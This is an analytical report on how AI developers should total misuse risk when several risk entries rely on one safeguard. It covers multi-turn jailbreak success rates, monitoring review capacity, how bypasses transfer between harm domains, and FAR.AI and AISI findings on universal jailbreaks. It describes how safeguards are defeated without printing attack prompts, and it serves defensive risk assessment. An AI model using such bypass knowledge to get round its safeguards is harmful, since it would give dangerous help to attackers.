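Attackers learn from refusals. They rephrase, add context or adopt a role, so the tenth attempt may be much better than the first. In Cisco tests covered by Help Net Security, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 gave way to a low single-digit percentage of single-message attacks and nearly 25% of multi-message ones. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the rate rose from about 18% to 73%. But Amazon's three Nova models gave way less often to multi-message attacks than to single-message ones, and Nova 2 Lite had the lowest multi-message rate of all fifteen models, at about 8%. These models are now a generation or more old. An assessor therefore can't derive a model's resistance to a persistent attacker from its single-message score, or even guess reliably whether it will be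 better or worse.

On the other hand, failures cluster because some attackers are unskilled, and a hundred attempts by someone with no useful ideas may be worth little more than one. Gray Swan's Arena figures suggest this. Its red-teamers sent 5.7 million messages and achieved 157,308 breaks, or 2.8% per message, yet only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants got any break. Participants averaged more than 1,200 messages each. If everyone had sent that many, with an independent 2.8% chance each time, practically everyone would have got a break. But participants surely sent different numbers of messages, and someone who gave up after ten would have had only about a 25% chance of a break even with the same independent chance per message, so part of the clustering may come from people who barely tried.

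A made-up comparison shows how much this matters. Take fifty attempts by one attacker and a safeguard that fails 1.4% of the time on a first attempt:

- If the attempts are independent, the attacker succeeds at least once with a probability of about 51%.
- If one attacker in ten is skilled and succeeds 14% of the time, while the rest never succeed, the average first attempt still works 1.4% of the time. But the chance that an attacker picked at random ever succeeds is only about 10%.
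- If the attacker learns, so that the success rate doubles after every ten attempts, the chance is about 99%.

One published rate is thus compatible with a yearly figure of 10% or 99%. An assessor can narrow this range by asking for results at two numbers of attempts. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* (2025) cites the International AI Safety Report for a success rate of about 50% when prompt-injection attackers get ten attempts. If attempts were independent, that would be 6.7% per attempt. A measured first-attempt rate of 2% for the same attackers would mean they learned between attempts, while a rate of 20% would mean some targets were much harder than others.

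The word "attempt" also needs a definition, because its meaning varies between sources and their percentages aren't directly comparable. In the Arena figures, an attempt is one message from a user. In Gray Swan's chemical and biological benchmarks, which include multi-message jailbreaks, it may be a whole conversation. For Gray Swan's prompt-injection results, iAfrica reports 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which is the chance of a compromise within 15 attacks. That would be about 0.16% per attack if the attacks were independent.

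### Usage monitoring and the people who read the flags

Monitoring often acts only after the user has read an answer, so its credit depends on how long the harm takes to occur. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* relays a Wall Street Journal report that some users who asked about poisons and biological weapons received step-by-step guides, which OpenAI employees thought a high-school biology student could follow. OpenAI's monitoring found the users and the company suspended their accounts, but they had already read the guides.

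How bad that is depends on what help the user still needs. OpenAI argues that making a biological weapon takes repeated help, which is a reasonable ground for crediting monitoring in that entry. *Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that also works on biological threats, reports the company's estimate that this would take weeks or months of questions. The argument doesn't apply to a harm that takes only one conversation, and safeguards can fail early in a conversation. Digital Trends' *Experts find it’s easy to manipulate AI chatbots* reports that Cisco's researchers got past the safeguards of several major chatbots within five turns.

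Lay and colleagues describe a refinery that took credit for an isolation valve that would contain a leak, but to close it an operator had to climb three 15-foot ladders and walk across a hot pipe. Nothing was wrong with the valve, but nobody could have reached it in time. For monitoring, the assessor should compare the time from the first suspicious message to the suspension of the account with the time the attacker needs to finish. If suspension takes longer, monitoring gets no credit for prevention, though it may still deserve some for limiting the damage, as a dike does around a leaking tank.

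Entries share review capacity, and a shortage is easy to miss because each entry looks fine alone. Suppose that all twenty entries credit one monitoring team with catching 90% of harmful attempts. The team can review 1,000 flags a day, where a flag is an automatic alert that an account needs human review. Each entry accounts for 100 flags a day, so each assessor finds ample capacity and writes 90%, even though the twenty entries together produce 2,000 flags a day.

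Together, however, the entries send 2,000 flags a day. If the team reads a random half of them, the catch rate is

0.90 × 1,000 / 2,000 = 45%.

If monitoring were the only safeguard, each entry's residual risk would be 0.55 units a year instead of 0.10, and the total for all twenty would be 11.0 instead of 2.0.

Instead of reading flags at random, the team could do better by reading every flag from the ten most serious entries and none from the others. The total would still be 11.0 if every entry carried equal harm, but real harms are unequal, so this order is clearly the right one. Assessors would have to give the other ten entries zero credit for monitoring, which they may be reluctant to do. If the team read flags strictly in order of arrival, the backlog would grow by 1,000 flags a day, and after a month a new flag would wait another month for a reader.

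More reviewers would restore the 90%, and so would a filter that halved the flags without losing the harmful ones. In either case, one person has to add up the flags from all entries before any entry can take the credit. The total also needs a margin for surges, since a widely shared jailbreak could multiply the flags in the week when monitoring matters most.

### Access controls and the users who pass them

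An access control does not stop an approved user who decides to misuse the model, or a thief who has an approved user's password. The vetting can also fail. Lay and colleagues rank administrative and procedural measures as the least effective kind of safeguard, and vetting is largely a procedure.

The credit should therefore depend on where the attempts would come from. Suppose that 80% of the attempts in an entry would come from outsiders, and that the control stops 95% of those. The other 20% would come from people who hold valid credentials, honestly or otherwise, and the control stops none of them. The failure probability per attempt is

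0.80 × 0.05 + 0.20 × 1 = 0.24.

An assessor who wrote 0.05 would understate the residual risk almost fivefold. Better vetting of outsiders can't bring the figure below 0.20 while the credential holders remain. The 20% is invented, and a real value would be hard to estimate, but leaving it out means assuming it is zero.

The same split affects the entry's other safeguards. If an access programme relaxes a classifier so that approved users can do legitimate security research, the entry can't credit the full classifier against those users. They need their own line in the entry, listing the safeguards that still apply to them, usually monitoring and the threat of losing access.

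Access control does little to reduce the risk in some entries. SecureBio sorts its BioTIER prompts into three tiers: the most dangerous topics, which it thinks developers should restrict; risky research that verified researchers should be able to do; and ordinary biology that should be open to everyone. Identity checks mainly help with the middle tier, so an assessor who credits them across all of biology is including areas where nobody checks identities.

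An access control can also lose its value while working as designed. Many specialised biological design tools are openly available, but others require a licence or admission to a trusted-user programme. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, warns that general AI systems may increasingly be able to approximate parts of what the restricted tools do. An attacker would then have less reason to get past the vetting, and the records would show no breach. An assessor who credits a restriction should therefore periodically check what people can do without the restricted tool, and lower the credit as substitutes improve.

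## Calculating total risk when entries share a safeguard

The assessor can add up the entries' residual risks to get the overall residual risk. Failures that coincide make a bad year much worse, but they don't change the average harm per year. The total is therefore not too low merely because one failure could affect every entry at once, though this is a common criticism of shared credit. The total is too low when attackers can reuse a bypass from one entry on another and the assessor's figures don't allow for that.

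### Why coinciding failures don't change the total

The 5% in the twenty-entry assessment had two possible readings. If the safeguard misses attempts at random, the total is

20 × 0.05 = 1.0 unit a year.

If instead somebody defeats it outright in one year out of twenty, and all twenty attempts succeed in that year, the total is

0.05 × 20 + 0.95 × 0 = 1.0 unit a year.

The totals agree because the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages, whether or not the parts are related. Bank regulators use the same rule. The Bank for International Settlements' capital rules require a bank that estimates its own credit risks to add up the expected, or average, losses on those exposures, excluding securitisations. The rules base the capital requirement on a separate calculation of unexpected losses, which are losses beyond that average.

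An AI risk assessment also needs both calculations, because the average hides most of the difference between the two kinds of failure.

| | Random misses | One shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| Average harm a year | 1.0 unit | 1.0 unit |
| Chance of any harm in a year | 0.64 | 0.05 |
| Chance that five or more entries fail in a year | 0.0026 | 0.05 |
| Chance that all twenty fail in a year | practically zero | 0.05 |

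If misses are random, most years have a little harm, and five or more failures occur in the same year about once every 400 years. If one shared failure causes all the misses, the harm is concentrated in one year out of 20 and the other 19 have none.

Whether the safeguard fails at random or all at once affects how much evidence a clean record provides. If it missed 5% of attempts at random, the chance of ten years without harm would be about one in 28,500, so a clean decade would be strong evidence that the true failure rate was below 5%. If it failed all at once, the chance of ten clean years would be about 60%, and the record would provide very little evidence.

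The sum also assumes that the harms themselves add up. Suppose that emergency services can cope with four incidents a year, and that every incident after the fourth does twice the harm. With random misses, the average rises only from 1.0 to about 1.003 units, because a fifth incident is so rare. With one shared failure, sixteen of the twenty incidents do double harm, and the average rises to

0.05 × (4 × 1 + 16 × 2) = 1.8 units a year.

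So the criticism is partly valid when simultaneous harms make each other worse. In that case, estimating the harm of a joint failure directly is better than lowering the credit in each entry, because each entry is correct when only that entry fails.

### When a bypass found for one entry works on another

So far, the 5% has been the chance that an entry fails from any cause, but an assessor rarely has that figure. A typical test measures how often one red team, pursuing one harm, gets past the safeguard. Outside the test, twenty groups of attackers may be pursuing twenty different harms, and any of them can publish what it finds. A ransomware gang that couldn't have found a jailbreak itself may copy one from a forum unrelated to ransomware.

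Let q be the chance that the attackers in one entry find a bypass on their own during a year. Let t be the chance of transfer, where a bypass found for one entry also works on another. An entry is exposed if its attackers have a working bypass from any source.

For an entry to stay protected, its own attackers must find nothing, which has probability 1 − q. The other groups must also fail to supply anything useful. Any one of them supplies a working bypass with probability q × t, because it has to find one and the bypass has to transfer. With n entries there are n − 1 other groups, so the chance that an entry is exposed is

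1 − (1 − q)(1 − qt)ⁿ⁻¹.

For n = 20, q = 0.05 and t = 0.25, this gives 1 − 0.95 × 0.9875¹⁹, or about 0.252. The total for twenty entries is therefore about 5.0 units a year, five times the recorded figure.

The formula comes from finance. In 2001, Mark Davis and Violet Lo modelled a set of bonds in which each bond can default on its own or because another bond defaulted. *Identifiability of Contagion Components amid Environmental Fluctuations in Aggregated Default Counts* (Mori, 2026) derives the average default probability in that model, which is the same formula with different symbols.

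The table below shows the total for several values of t. The third column is for the case where every group makes its attempt at the end of the year, when all the year's bypasses are available. The last column is for the case where discoveries and attempts are spread evenly over the year, so an attempt in March can use only the bypasses other groups had found by then.

| Chance of transfer, t | Chance that an entry is exposed by year-end | Total, attempts at year-end | Total, attempts spread over the year |
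|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.05 | 9.4% | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 0.10 | 13.6% | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| 0.25 | 25.2% | 5.0 | 3.1 |
| 0.50 | 41.3% | 8.3 | 4.9 |
| 1 | 64.2% | 12.8 | 7.8 |

A 5% transfer chance nearly doubles the year-end total, because each entry can be exposed by a transfer from any of nineteen other groups. The effect grows with the number of entries. With two hundred entries, the same transfer chance would raise each entry's chance of exposure from 5% to about 42%.

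In both the bottom row (t = 1) and the earlier shared-failure case, one successful bypass exposes every entry, but the totals are 12.8 and 1.0 because the 5% means something different in each. In the shared-failure case, it was the chance that anyone defeats the safeguard in a year, while at t = 1 it is the chance for each of twenty separate groups. The chance that at least one of those groups succeeds is 64%. An assessor who writes "failure probability 5%" without saying whether it applies to each group or to all groups together could mean either.

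Critics usually describe the error in terms of risk reduction, which makes it look much smaller than it does in terms of residual risk. Without the safeguard, the twenty entries carry 20 units of risk a year, and the assessment credits the safeguard with removing 19. At t = 0.25 with attempts at year-end, the safeguard actually removes about 15. The assessment therefore overstates the reduction by 27% but understates the residual risk fivefold, at 1 unit instead of about 5. The error in residual risk matters more because people use residual risk to decide whether to release a model.

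An assessor can also make the opposite mistake of counting transfer twice. This happens if testers tried every known bypass on every entry and the assessor then puts their results through the formula. Those results already include transfer, so the simple sum is right.

### Who shares bypasses, and other assumptions

The year-end column is based on the assumption that every group shares every bypass at once and that every other group notices. If groups keep their bypasses to themselves and each entry involves different attackers, the total stays at 1.0 whatever the transfer chance t is. If groups share half of all bypasses, the assessor can multiply t by one half, so a transfer chance of 0.5 gives the same total as a chance of 0.25 with full sharing. Real attackers have a reason to publish a jailbreak, because it brings them attention, and a reason to keep it private, because the developer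 may also notice it and the jailbreak may stop working.

The formula also ignores repair, so a bypass found in January still works in December. This is too pessimistic for a developer who fixes bypasses quickly. The formula also assumes one attempt per entry each year, which succeeds exactly when there is a working bypass.

Rullière, Dorobantu and Cousin (2009), in *An extension of Davis and Lo's contagion model*, list the original model's other assumptions. In terms of risk entries, they are:

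- Every group has the same chance q, and one group's success tells nothing about another's.
- The transfer chance t is the same for every pair of entries, and each transfer is independent of the rest.
- One working bypass is enough to expose an entry.
- A bypass doesn't pass through one entry to reach a third.

The first two are convenient simplifications. A bypass for ransomware would probably transfer more easily to data theft than to chemical weapons. With enough test results, an assessor could replace the single t with a separate value for each pair of hazards.

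The third makes the total too high if an attacker needs to combine two bypasses. Rullière and colleagues extend the model to cases where one infection isn't enough. If a group that found no bypass itself needed two working ones from others, the year-end total at t = 0.25 would be about 1.4 instead of 5.0.

The fourth makes the total too low. Suppose a jailbreak written for ransomware also works for data theft but not for sabotaging a water system. Data thieves may then adapt it, and their version may work for sabotage. The formula includes the spread from ransomware to data theft but not the spread from data theft to sabotage.

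Even a correct average doesn't show how likely the worst years are. A transfer rate of t = 0.25 could mean that every bypass works on about a quarter of the other entries. It could also mean that one bypass in four works on every entry, like a universal jailbreak in the broadest sense, and the rest work only on the entry where they were found. The average is 5.0 units in both cases, but the chance that all twenty entries are exposed in the same year is about one in ten thousand in the first case and 22% in the second. Testers should report how many entries each bypass reached, because an average transfer rate can't distinguish the two cases.

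Mori describes a version of the second case, by Torri, Giacometti and Farina, in which some firms can be immune to contagion. For AI, an immune entry might be one with its own specially trained classifier that other groups' bypasses don't defeat. If half of the twenty entries were immune, the total at t = 0.25 would fall from 5.0 to about 3.0. Each immune entry would still contribute its original 5%, from its own attackers.

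Failures can also cluster for a reason unrelated to sharing. A faulty model update might weaken the safeguard in every entry at once, making that a bad year for all of them. If each entry's 5% is an average over good and bad years, the total stays at 1.0, as it did with one shared failure. Transfer, by contrast, raises the total because it exposes entries whose own attackers would have failed.

Evidence from finance suggests that it is hard to distinguish these causes using a record of incidents. Mori fitted three models to 104 years of corporate default counts from Moody's. A model in which all firms share the same economic conditions fitted better than either contagion model alone. When Mori let default probabilities vary from year to year and then added contagion of the Davis and Lo type, the fit improved substantially for all firms together and for the riskier ones. The evidence was weaker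 for the safest firms, which rarely default. Torri-type contagion, in which one infectious default is enough to endanger every firm that isn't immune, was largely indistinguishable from a bad economic year. AI developers have only a few years of data, and serious incidents are rare, so yearly counts alone are unlikely to show whether bypasses transfer. Testing each bypass directly on other entries is a better way to find out.

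### How process engineers add up the demands on one system

Process engineers faced a similar problem when several faults could lead to the same accident. Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) usually considers one starting event at a time. Marszal (2023) says in *Expanding from LOPA to quantitative bow tie analysis* that this can leave a safeguard too weak when it has to guard against several causes.

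In *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach* (2020), Colin Chambers of the UK Health and Safety Executive works through the example of a petrol tank that fills from a ship about fifty times a year. Five starting events could make it overflow and cause an explosion. The site already has an alarm with an operator who responds to it, a second operator who checks the level, and an automatic trip that stops the flow. The target is no more than one such accident in ten million years.

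For example, staff connect the wrong tank about once in 200 fills, or 0.25 times a year. Chambers multiplies that by 0.8 for delayed ignition and 0.03 for calm weather, which lets vapour collect, and then by 0.1 for each of the three layers. The result is 6 accidents in a million years. To meet the target of 0.1 accidents in a million years, the site needs a further safeguard whose probability of failing when needed is at most 0.1 / 6, or about 0.017.

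| Starting event | Accidents per million years with existing layers | Highest failure probability for the new safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Level gauge sticks or reads low | 3.29 | 0.030 |
| Staff connect the wrong tank | 6.00 | 0.017 |
| Staff miscalculate the free space | 6.00 | 0.017 |
| Ship sends too much fuel | 6.00 | 0.017 |
| Inlet valve fails open | 0.66 | 0.152 |
| **All five together** | **21.9** | **0.0046** |

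An analyst who designs for the worst single event would choose a safeguard that fails 1.7% of the time. But all five events rely on the same safeguard, so it must fail no more than 0.46% of the time. That raises the requirement from safety integrity level 1 to the stricter level 2 in the industry's grading system. Chambers compares adding the events together to an "OR" gate in a fault tree diagram, where any one of several inputs is enough to cause the accident.

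The figures are typical of studies Chambers has reviewed, although neither Chambers nor the Health and Safety Executive endorses them for use elsewhere. The gap also depends on the mix of events. If one event had caused nearly all the risk, designing for that event alone would have been nearly right.

Chambers has seen many studies that took a single line from a hazard review without looking at the other lines for the same accident. An AI assessment invites the same habit, since the assessor works on one entry at a time. Suppose that the developer wants the whole twenty-entry assessment to stay below 0.05 units a year. Taken alone, any one entry needs a safeguard that fails at most 5% of the time. Together, the twenty entries need one that fails at most

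0.05 / 20 = 0.0025,

or 0.25% of the time. The comparison isn't exact, because Chambers's five events all lead to one explosion, while AI entries lead to different harms. The assessor therefore has to express those harms in a common unit before adding them, which is often harder than the addition. And the sum allows for the number of entries but not for transfer. If the 0.25% came from testing each entry separately, transfer could still push the total above the limit.

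### Crediting one safeguard twice in the same entry

The tank example also shows when one safeguard can be credited in several rows. The alarm gets its level reading from the tank gauge. Chambers credits the alarm with a tenfold reduction in the three rows that start with a mistake by staff or the ship, because the gauge still works. In the row where the gauge itself has failed, Chambers gives the alarm no credit. An analyst who credited it there too, as one of the Buncefield studies did, would record 0.33 accidents per million years for that row instead of 3.29, making the total about 13% too low.

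Parts of a nuclear reactor that sound separate can depend on each other in the same way. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Glossary of Risk-Related Terms in Support of Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* gives an example in its entry for "cutset", a combination of failures that leads to an accident. A reactor loses outside power and has to run its electric cooling pumps on emergency generators. If all the generators fail, the pumps stop even if nothing is wrong with them. It would therefore be a mistake to list pump failure as a third condition for the accident, alongside the loss of outside power and the generator failure. If the pumps had a 1% chance of failing by themselves, an analyst who multiplied by that 1% would understate the risk a hundredfold.

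In the twenty-entry assessment, crediting the safeguard under two names would reduce an entry's risk from 0.05 to 0.0025. If the mistake affects one entry, the total falls from 1.0 to 0.9525, which hardly anyone would notice. If a template has copied it into all twenty, the total falls to 0.05 and the assessment understates the risk by a factor of twenty.

The gap is even wider if bypasses also transfer. With double credit in every row and a true transfer chance of 0.25, the recorded total would be 0.05 units. The real total would be about 5.0 if the attempts come at year-end, or about 100 times as much. Correcting the multiplication would close only about a fifth of the difference.

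### Counting one harm in two entries

Overlapping entries, by contrast, make the total too high. Suppose that two of the twenty entries, "ransomware" and "attacks on hospitals", both describe the same expected attack, a ransomware attack on a hospital, and that another pair overlaps in the same way. The assessment then lists twenty attempts a year when only eighteen are expected.

| | As recorded | After removing duplicates |
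|---|---|---|
| Risk without the safeguard | 20 | 18 |
| Residual risk | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Risk reduction | 19 | 17.1 |

The safeguard still removes 95% of the risk, but both the residual risk and the amount removed are about 11% too high. A cautious assessor might accept an overstated residual risk, but an overstated reduction is harder to excuse because a developer may use it to exaggerate the safeguard's value.

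The result can be worse when the duplicate entries credit different safeguards. Suppose the ransomware entry credits a classifier with removing 0.95 units of harm, and the hospital entry credits usage monitoring with removing 0.90. Adding the two gives a reduction of 1.85 units, although the attack would have caused only one unit of harm. If the two safeguards fail independently, the real reduction is 1 − 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.995 units.

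Most overlaps are partial. For example, a ransomware entry and a hospital-attack entry might each list one expected attack a year. If 40% of the hospital attacks are ransomware attacks already counted in the first entry, the expected total is 1.6 attacks a year, not 2. The simplest correction is to assign each kind of attack to one entry and put a cross-reference in the other. Deleting the hospital entry could leave real harm out of the total, since the other 60% of hospital attacks appear nowhere else.

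Duplicates also distort the transfer formula, because n is the number of groups looking for bypasses, not the number of entries. With eighteen real groups instead of twenty, the year-end total at t = 0.25 is 4.2 units, so the duplicates overstate it by about 20%. Splitting one entry into five more detailed ones causes the same problem, because the split creates no new attackers. If all five entries describe the same group, they should count as one in the formula. If the group divides its effort among five targets, each part needs a smaller q.

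### Measuring how much depends on one safeguard

The total doesn't show how much of the assessment rests on any one safeguard. Nuclear engineers have a measure for this called risk achievement worth. NRC defines it as the increase in risk if a part of the plant were failed or always unavailable, and allows analysts to express the increase as a ratio or a difference. As a ratio, it is

total risk with the safeguard assumed failed / total risk with the safeguard working as credited.

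Total risk is 1.0 unit with the shared safeguard working and 20 units without it, so the safeguard's risk achievement worth is 20.

Compare an assessment in which every entry has its own separate safeguard, also with a failure probability of 5%. The total is again 1.0. If one of these safeguards fails, its entry rises to 1 unit while the other nineteen stay at 0.05, which gives

(1 + 19 × 0.05) / 1.0 = 1.95.

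Both assessments report the same total risk, but a single safeguard failure can multiply that total by twenty in the assessment whose entries share a safeguard, and by just under two in the one whose entries each have their own.

*Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications* (Vesely, Davis and colleagues, 1983) defines both risk achievement worth, which shows how much the risk would rise if a part were lost, and risk reduction worth, which shows how much it would fall if the part worked perfectly. It recommends risk reduction worth for choosing what to improve and risk achievement worth for deciding what to maintain most carefully. For the shared safeguard, risk would fall by 1 unit a year if it were perfected and rise by 19 if it were lost. A developer with one engineer to spare would probably do better to have that engineer check that the safeguard is running than look for small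 improvements.

This measure can miss the importance of a group of parts. *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000), a letter from the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to the head of the NRC, warns that a group may matter even when none of its members does. It quotes one set of thresholds under which a part is highly significant if it has a risk achievement worth above 2 and accounts for more than 0.5% of the risk, if it accounts for more than 10% of the risk, or if its risk achievement worth is above 100. Each of the twenty separate safeguards has a risk achievement worth of 1.95 and accounts for 5% of the risk, so each would narrowly miss being rated highly significant. If they all ran on one account system, a failure of that system would expose every entry, and the system would have a risk achievement worth of 20. This is another reason to give shared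 components their own column in the table of safeguards.

Draft guidance from the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI) deals with this by judging failures that disable several parts at once separately from single-part failures, and by giving them a higher threshold of 20. The shared safeguard in the example would score exactly 20. AI assessors shouldn't borrow either threshold, because both came from reactor practice and the Advisory Committee says any choice of threshold is somewhat arbitrary. Ranking the safeguards by their scores avoids the need for a threshold.

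A low score can also be misleading. With full transfer and attempts at year-end, the true total with the safeguard in place is 12.8 units, so its risk achievement worth is only 20 / 12.8, or about 1.6. The score is low because the safeguard already fails so often, but a reader might conclude that little depends on it. The ratio can also stay the same when risk falls. Suppose that independent usage monitoring stops half of all attempts in ten of the entries. The total is then 0.75 units with the shared safeguard and 15 without it. The ratio is still 20, although losing the safeguard would now add 14.25 units of harm instead of 19. The assessment should therefore give both totals beside the ratio, and calculate the total with the safeguard in place from failure rates that include transfer.

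## Testing how many entries one bypass reopens

The transfer formula needs an estimate of how often a bypass found for one risk entry works on another. Published tests indicate that a single jailbreak can reopen most or all of the entries in one domain, such as cyber misuse, and that some jailbreaks reach several domains. But a well-defended domain can withstand attacks that work in the others. Some critics of shared credit in effect set the estimate at 100%, because they expect one universal jailbreak to reopen every entry at once. That estimate may be nearly right for an assessment that covers only cyber misuse, but wrong for one that also covers biological weapons.

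### What "universal" means

Developers and testers use "universal jailbreak" to mean something narrower than a jailbreak that works on everything. Anthropic means one that unblocks an entire class of harmful behaviours. The definition Davies uses, as noted earlier, concerns harmful processes that take many interactions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) defines universal jailbreaks as those that work on many different prohibited requests without a redesign for each one. A candidate from outside red-teamers passes OpenAI's first check if it produces prohibited output on "multiple examples", which could all come from one domain.

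FAR.AI, a research non-profit in Berkeley, gives the most exact definition of a universal jailbreak. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) defines a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds on at least 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five domains. Each domain has 72 requests, so 54 successes in one domain are enough.

Those failures could cover a whole risk entry. Half of the cyber requests are divided evenly among six topics, including malware, data theft and denial of service (flooding a service until it stops working). A jailbreak could fail on all six denial-of-service requests in that half and still qualify easily. If an assessment had a separate entry for denial of service, this "universal" jailbreak wouldn't reopen it.

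The threshold can also understate the damage from a jailbreak. One that worked on 70% of biological requests wouldn't count as universal in biology, but it would still reopen the biology entry.

None of these definitions requires success on every entry of an assessment. If testers report a universal jailbreak, it is useful for a reviewer to ask which requests they tried it on.

### FAR.AI's test of four models in five domains

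Between the end of June and mid-July 2026, Timm and colleagues tested Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber.

The team built 1,500 attacks from 67 components, most of them adapted from public sources. A program combined components at random to make 1,000 attacks, and one experienced red-teamer chose the combinations for the other 500. Each attack could carry any harmful request, so the team could run the same attack in every domain. The study therefore tests whether attacks transfer between domains as well as how strong each model's safeguards are.

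The team first tried every attack on eight requests in each domain. Attacks that succeeded on at least four were tried on 24 new requests, and those that succeeded on at least half of the 24 were tried on all 72. The team decided this separately for each domain, so an attack could drop out in biology and continue in cyber. Three automated graders scored every answer for compliance, relevance and harmful detail, and an answer counted as a success only if it passed all three.

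| | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | 63 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided attacks | 385 | 231 | 0 | 0 |
| Average cost of finding one by random search | $58 | $278 | over $14,000 | over $14,000 |

The expert's pool was half the size of the random one, so the raw counts understate the value of expertise. About 77% of the expert's attacks on Grok 4.5 were universal in some domain, compared with 6% of the random ones. For Gemini 3.1 Pro the shares were 46% and 2%.

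The average cost is the money spent divided by the number of jailbreaks found. The figures for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are estimates of the least an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, if one exists. Timm and colleagues also estimate the cost to an attacker who tries candidates one at a time and stops at the first reliable one. Outside biology, that cost is $102 to $206 per domain for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

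Both measures rank the models in the same order, but they can rank domains differently. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement of the study, gives an average cost of $24 for Grok 4.5 in cyber and describes cyber as the model's weakest domain. But cyber is the most expensive of the model's four open domains for an attacker who stops at the first reliable jailbreak. An assessor can use these costs to compare models but shouldn't use them to decide which entry is weaker. The costs also depend on the attacker having FAR.AI's tools.

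### How many domains each jailbreak reached

The jailbreaks that random search found mostly worked in a single domain. Expert guidance produced many more that worked in three or more.

None of the 1,500 attacks was universal in biology on Grok 4.5, so none worked in all five domains. A jailbreak found in one of the other four domains could therefore work in at most three more. FAR.AI claims in its announcement that a $58 attack extracted harmful information from Grok 4.5 "across every domain", but the study doesn't support this for biology if the attack had to be universal there to count.

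The previous version, Grok 4.3, had ten universal jailbreaks in biology under expert guidance. Grok 4.5 had none, while the number in each of the other four domains stayed about the same or rose. SpaceXAI seems to have strengthened its biological safeguards but not the others. An assessor could miss this difference by looking only at the biological result, which might suggest that the whole model had become safer, or only at the total, which might suggest that nothing had improved.

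The zero result in biology is weaker evidence than it looks because the automated graders were too strict. Timm and colleagues compared them with human judgements of 600 responses and found that the graders wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless responses and missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks. In biology, the graders missed 20 out of 60. If they missed a third of successes for every attack, a jailbreak that worked on every biological request would score 67%, below the 75% threshold. The miss rate can't be that uniform, since ten attacks on Grok 4.3 passed, but some attacks on Grok 4.5 may have worked well in biology without being counted.

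The domains also correspond to different attackers, which is why the team chose them, according to *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with FAR.AI's Adam Gleave. A jailbreak that transfers between two domains therefore raises total risk.

Newer versions have replaced all four models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* covers a revised GPT-5.6 Sol, and the company has since released GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra. Google now has Gemini 4 models, Anthropic has Claude Fable 5.1 and SpaceXAI has Grok 4.6. The study is still useful for showing how unevenly jailbreaks spread across domains, but an assessor can't reuse its counts for a current model.

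### Why a count of zero doesn't mean a model is secure

The zero for GPT-5.6 Sol shows that 1,500 prepared attacks failed, but AISI had already broken the same model's cyber safeguards. OpenAI's system card, published on 9 July, a few days before FAR.AI tested the model, reports that AISI had found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing so far, often developing them within hours. Some let the model complete long tasks in areas such as vulnerability discovery and exploit development, and appeared to leave its skills intact.

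Several differences could explain why AISI found jailbreaks and FAR.AI didn't. AISI could read the reasoning of OpenAI's safety monitor and the exact wording of its policies, and see in real time how the classifiers labelled each attempt. A real attacker would have none of this information. FAR.AI used ordinary access to the model and excluded attacks that adapt to the model's responses. One excluded method was AISI's automated way to produce universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, announced in February 2026.

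The two teams may also have tested different safeguards. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific jailbreaks AISI reported, so some may no longer have worked when FAR.AI began testing. But AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

Results for the previous model, GPT-5.5, differed in the same way. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in it. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI found one in six hours that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had identified, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version.

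This is the published result closest to what the critics describe. If a model's assessment consisted of Anthropic's nine prohibited cyber uses, a jailbreak with that reach would probably reopen all nine entries. The reported test used only cyber requests, so the result doesn't support conclusions about biological entries.

An accurate record for GPT-5.6 Sol at launch would include the facts that privileged testers had found universal cyber jailbreaks, that OpenAI had mitigated the reported ones, and that simple attacks had produced none. Recording only "no universal jailbreak found" would omit the privileged testers' findings, which are the most important part.

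### Why a bypass may work on other entries

A model may refuse a request for ransomware and a request for a nerve agent through the same learned mechanism. Refusal training covers many kinds of harm, but it doesn't necessarily produce a separate defence for each. If a jailbreak interferes with that shared mechanism, the topic of the request may make little difference to whether the jailbreak works.

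*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi and colleagues, 2024) reports evidence for a common mechanism. The researchers studied 13 chat models whose internal workings are open to researchers. In each, refusal depended largely on a single "direction", a pattern in the model's internal activity that can be stronger or weaker. The model largely stopped refusing harmful requests when they removed the pattern, and refused harmless ones when they added it.

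Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) later found, in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, that several directions can control refusal, some of them independent of each other. A bypass that affects one of them could leave another working, so transfer may be partial even when refusal training is the only safeguard. Both studies changed the models' internals, which a customer of a hosted service can't do, so they give a reason to expect transfer but don't estimate how often it happens.

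FAR.AI's results fit a mixture of shared and separate weaknesses. Some attack components raised the success rate in every domain on both Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Others raised it in some domains but had little or no effect in others.

The expert's attacks also tended to succeed most often against the same models and domains as the random ones. Across the ten combinations of those two models and five domains, the rank correlation between the two success rates was 0.93, where 1 would mean an identical order. A developer with little money for testing could therefore use cheap random attacks to find the weakest entries, but because the expert's attacks were stronger, the random ones would badly understate how weak those entries are.

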